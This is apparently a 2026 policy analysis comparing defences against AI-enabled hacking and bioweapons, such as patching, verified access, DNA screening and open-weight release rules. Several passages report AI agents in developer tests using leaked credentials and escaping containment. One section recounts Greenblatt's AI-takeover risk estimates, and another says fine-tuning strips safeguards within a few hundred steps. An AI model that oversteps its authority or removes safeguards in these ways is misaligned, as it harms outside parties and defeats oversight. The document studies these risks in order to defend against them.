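Most documented intruders got in through familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software. An organisation that fixes these is harder to attack, whether the attacker uses Claude, a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 or no AI. It is also safer from incidents during AI tests, since OpenAI's agents used accounts whose login details were already exposed online. Companies that stop leaking access keys make it harder for criminals to run closed models at someone else's expense.

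Patching has become more urgent because AI can turn a published fix into a working attack. Users are exposed for roughly this long:

days exposed = days until the update is installed − days needed to build an attack

If an update takes 30 days to reach a computer and an attacker needs 14 days, the computer is exposed for 16 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to 2 days, the exposure grows to 28 days. Installing the update within 7 days would reduce it to 5 days, which is less than before the attacker had AI.

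The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), reports that new AI models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%, which leaves more than eleven times as many to fix. AI can help write the fixes, but someone still has to test and install them, and a hospital may be unable to update old equipment at all.

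The evidence for this priority is indirect, because it comes from how attackers got in rather than from a trial measuring how many AI-assisted attacks better security prevents. The work also falls on millions of organisations, many of which have neglected it for years, and it does little against a previously unknown flaw or an employee who is tricked into handing over a password.

### Hacking: identity checks and verified access

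The best argument for focusing on closed models first is that most documented attackers used them and the few companies that run them could act immediately. Those companies can check customers' identities, keep records long enough to spot patterns and warn each other about suspicious users.

Identity checks deter individuals more than large operations. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February used about 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges. If a stricter check had added $10 to the cost of each false identity, the operators would have paid about $240,000 more, or 1.5 cents per exchange. A company training a competing model could afford that, but a petty criminal who had to pay the extra $10 after every ban might give up.

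**Verified access** means relaxing safeguards for people who can show a legitimate need. DNA suppliers have worked on the same problem for longer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes a growing consensus that suppliers should check every customer's identity, but check legitimacy and intended use only when an order contains a sequence of concern. AI developers could similarly ask little of ordinary customers and much more of those who want hacking help without the usual safeguards.

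Such checks need not cost much. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks on DNA customers cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. At those prices, vetting 100,000 security professionals would cost between $118,000 and $1.4 million. Delay and exclusion are probably bigger problems than cost, because independent researchers and small charities may struggle to prove that they are legitimate.

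Evidence that verified access prevents attacks is still limited. Anthropic had reported no outside cyberattack using a Mythos-class model as of August 2026, but few people had access and the period was short. Approved access can also leak, as it did with Mythos Preview.

**Data retention and information sharing** help developers catch people who spread an attack over many requests or accounts, though they somewhat reduce honest customers' privacy. Without sharing, someone Anthropic bans can look like a new customer to Google. These measures don't stop someone running an open-weight model on a private computer, so they will prevent less harm as open-weight models improve.

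### Hacking: delaying open-weight models and containing tests

If one developer withholds its weights, that delays public access to that level of ability only until another developer publishes a comparable model. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks, so withholding GLM-5.2 alone would have given defenders only weeks. An agreement among developers could give them longer, but it fails if any one developer publishes. If five developers could each publish a dangerous model and each has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

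A staged release may be more realistic. The developer first offers the model as a closed service, watches how people use it and publishes the weights later. For hacking, it would make sense to let defenders use the model to find flaws, and to publish the weights only once the makers of important software had delivered the fixes.

Casper and colleagues describe more technical forms of partial release, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's servers or making the model run only on approved hardware. So far these methods are slow, easy to attack or practical only for special purposes.

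Containing tests takes less effort because only a few companies and institutes test the strongest models. Toner argues that this should be a priority because dangerous models exist inside companies before release rules apply to them. Simple precautions would have helped in several incidents. With live monitoring, for example, AISI could have noticed its agents' behaviour within minutes instead of three days. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

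Protecting weights from theft matters most when open-weight models are far behind closed ones. Someone who steals the best closed model today gets its hacking ability about four to seven months before an open-weight model matches it. If governments delayed open-weight releases, that lead would grow, theft would become more rewarding, and developers would need to spend more on security.

### Biology: why DNA screening comes first

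Scientists routinely order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. In synthesis screening, the supplier checks whether the order contains DNA that comes from a dangerous organism or codes for a toxin, and whether the customer has a good reason to want it.

IFP and its research partners considered more than 200 other points at which someone could interrupt a biological attack, and none looked as promising as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA. Ordering it also reveals much more about a person's intentions than buying ordinary laboratory equipment does. And only about 200 companies supply gene-length DNA, far fewer than the people who can download an AI model.

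Screening does not work well yet. In a test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material that screening should have stopped, according to ACSH, an American science organisation. UNMC, a medical centre in Nebraska, quotes the researchers' conclusion that "nearly all" screening practices in use in October 2023 had failed. IFP notes that people have argued over the method of one such study but says unpublished tests support the general finding.

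IFP worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model what share of suppliers would need to screen orders. If only a few screen, an attacker can go elsewhere, so raising coverage from 10% to 20% does almost nothing. The benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50–60%, and IFP aims for more than 80%. Much of the effect comes from deterrence. If 80% of suppliers screen and those suppliers catch 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who chooses blindly has a 72% chance of being caught on the first order. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them, which is why IFP opposes public lists of those that do.

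RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares three policies over ten years:

| Policy in the EU | Average net benefit per year |
|---|---:|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of EU research funding | €1.1 billion |
| Mandatory screening | €4.6 billion |

RAND estimates that mandatory screening would bring €6 in benefits for every €1 spent, which implies annual costs of roughly €0.9 billion. These figures depend heavily on assumptions about rare disasters, and some of RAND's funding came from Sentinel Bio, which supports biosecurity work. RAND's ranking of policies is more convincing than the amounts, because it follows from how easily a buyer can avoid each policy. RAND also accounted for attackers who try suppliers outside the EU, and it probably overestimated the cost of checking customers.

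### What the American screening policy covers

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy on DNA screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that a government standards body has tested, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, which must refuse any job the software has not authorised. It takes full effect in October 2027.

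This policy is much stronger than voluntary guidance, because a researcher who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. But it doesn't apply to privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. In RAND's European model, such a policy delivers only about a quarter of the net benefit of mandatory screening. Grant holders also have to know which suppliers qualify, so the policy may remove some of the uncertainty that IFP wants to preserve.

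Congress could close the gap with a law covering every gene synthesis supplier, and NTI wants it to do so by combining two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. The Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require all suppliers that sell to American customers to screen orders, and would set up audits and tests of their screening, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House bill has been in committee since its introduction on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

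Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of it in June 2026. The AI companies would bear little of the cost, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too. IFP explains that responsible suppliers want a common rule because they now lose business to competitors that skip the checks.

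Screening would still miss some of the recorded cases. The alleged ricin plot in Gujarat relied on castor beans, not synthetic DNA. The group studying bird flu probably already had samples of the virus, and a state weapons programme could make its own DNA. AI tools can also design variants that some screening systems don't recognise. Screening is therefore most useful against individuals and small groups who want to build a pandemic virus, and least useful against governments.

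### Biology: what closed developers can add

Classifiers on closed models are the next layer of defense, and they matter more in biology than in hacking because a single successful biological attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic's contractors had access to powerful models without these classifiers for almost a year, so checking that classifiers cover every route to a model is as important as improving the classifier on the main product.

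Verified access is harder to get right for biologists than for security professionals. A university can confirm that a virologist works there, but a hidden weapons programme could give its scientists equally genuine credentials. Verification would still stop a novice from posing as a virologist.

Developers could also report more suspicious users. Under the new American policy, suspicious DNA orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. OpenAI had no legal duty to report the users who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and it reported none of them. A reporting duty would let investigators connect worrying conversations with purchases. It would also produce reports about many people who meant no harm, so it would need a stricter test than the mere mention of a poison.

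### How much protection can developers build into open weights?

Tamper resistance means training a model so that users can't easily remove its safeguards. Researchers measure it by how many fine-tuning steps (small rounds of further training) the safeguards survive. Casper and colleagues report that developers of these methods often claim resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but that the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

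Even resistance to thousands of training steps may offer little protection in practice. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, which anyone able to pay for laboratory work could afford. Making tampering a thousand times as expensive would raise the price to tens of thousands of dollars, which would deter many individuals but no government. The attacker would also need suitable training data, though Casper and colleagues don't know how much of an obstacle that is. Filtering dangerous biology out of the original training data remains the most promising approach, but an attacker with enough money and suitable data could still train the model on what was removed.

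Testing an open-weight model before release is essential because the developer can't reverse the release afterward, but it makes the model safer only if the developer is prepared to act on the result. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing before release what malicious fine-tuning could do. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests.

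One proposal is a tiered system in which more capable models have to meet stricter conditions and only verified users can get the weights of the most dangerous ones. This would not affect most open-weight models. But the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked even though researchers had to apply for them, so the most restricted tier would need far better security than an application form.

### Greenblatt's case against campaigning to withhold open weights

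Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks that open-weight models could cause many deaths but that people worried about AI's largest risks should not campaign against them yet. He argues this in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

He considers open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models had this ability. Most of that figure comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year:

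0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year

Reaching 100,000 requires an added chance of about 0.33%, or some pandemics worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt allows for very deadly pandemics and copycat attacks, and calls the estimate quite uncertain.

Greenblatt accepts this harm because he is more worried about AI systems escaping human control altogether. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. He thinks open-weight models reduce the risk of a takeover by letting outside researchers study and modify powerful systems and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

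With a world population of 8 billion, a 20% loss is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Open weights would have to reduce that by only a tiny fraction to make up for a year of deaths from biological weapons:

100,000 ÷ 1,600,000,000 ≈ 0.006%

This explains how someone can expect 100,000 deaths a year and still not oppose the release. But the conclusion is fragile, because if open weights increased the risk of a takeover by 0.006%, perhaps by speeding up AI development, they would double the expected deaths instead of cancelling them. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models, preferring much smaller ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain, but expected researchers to use larger models over time.

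He does not endorse such releases, which he calls "unilateral and aggressive", and says that developers should test for biological risk, filter their training data and keep their safety promises. He would probably oppose open weights once models could significantly speed up AI research, survive and copy themselves without human help, or help develop new biological weapons. Open-weight models are much closer to those thresholds now than when he wrote.

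Greenblatt also supports better DNA screening, which he thinks could remove most of the risk from amateurs. If screening removed 60% of that risk and data filtering halved the rest, his estimate of 100,000 expected deaths would fall to 20,000. Someone who rejects his view of AI takeover can still agree with him about these measures.

### Who decides, and whom do the rules bind?

Supporters of open weights also argue that restrictions concentrate power. Tse and colleagues say openness lowers barriers to entry and gives people in poorer countries a say in how AI develops. If only a few companies have the strongest models, those companies and their governments decide who may use them. Users of Fable 5 lost access to it in June 2026 because of one American order, but they would have kept an open-weight model they had downloaded.

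This is a strong argument against a general ban, but a weaker one against testing the few most capable models. An independent body could test them without favouring any company. Whoever sets the pass mark would still have considerable power, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

The other common objection is that national rules can't bind foreign developers. The strongest open-weight models come from China, so an American law that covered only American developers would restrict the weaker models and leave the strongest available. The EU can pressure any company that wants to do business there, including Chinese ones, but it can't stop people from downloading a file published elsewhere.

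Agreement with Chinese developers may be possible. Z.ai helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, and researchers from Alibaba and other Chinese organisations contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which describes managing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest. But neither document is binding, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 despite its strong hacking ability.

### How the measures compare

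The ratings below are judgements, since few of these measures have faced a direct test.

| Measures | Value against hacking | Value against biological weapons | Main cost | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and basic security | Highest | Little | Work for millions of organisations | Unknown flaws, deceived employees |
| DNA synthesis screening | None | Highest | Checks on suppliers and buyers | Natural toxins, existing samples, state laboratories |
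| Identity checks, verified access, data retention and information sharing | High, but falling | High | Privacy, delays for honest users | Models on private computers |
| Testing, staging or withholding open weights | Moderate, buys weeks or months | High if most leading developers take part | Less research, competition and defensive use | Existing copies, developers who refuse |
| Tamper resistance | Low | Low to moderate | Research, some loss of useful ability | Anyone with modest skill and money |
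| Isolated tests, live monitoring, contractor checks and protection of weights | Moderate | Moderate | Modest, for few organisations | Misuse of ordinary products |

### What governments are doing

**The European Union** has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to examine general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market (Borak, 2026, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*). Officials can also demand technical records, question staff and order changes (JURIST, 2026, *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies*). The office was hiring 38 more people (Fortune, 2026). The EU's voluntary compliance code covers both closed and open-weight models, but for open-weight models the code has to rely mostly on safeguards applied before release.

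The first big test concerns containment failures. The AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked for more information, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The European Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales.

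The companies may have a good defence, because the law exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the exemption holds, the EU's main AI law will barely apply to the period that worries Toner most, when companies use their strongest models internally.

**The United States** relies more on informal pressure. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. But the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Early access could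 give defenders time to prepare for a new closed model, but the framework doesn't cover a developer's internal use before that access begins, and Chinese developers have little reason to take part.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act** would let the government block a dangerous model, but would not set general safety standards that every developer has to meet.
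- **The MONITOR Act** would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. That could cover American open-weight models while there is still time to stop them, but not accidents in earlier tests.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to outsiders without being told to. It is the only one of the three aimed squarely at containment failures, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

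The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The report recommends keeping Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American alternatives. These measures could protect American organisations from hidden flaws in the models they use, but they would do almost nothing to stop criminal misuse, because criminals could still download the same models.
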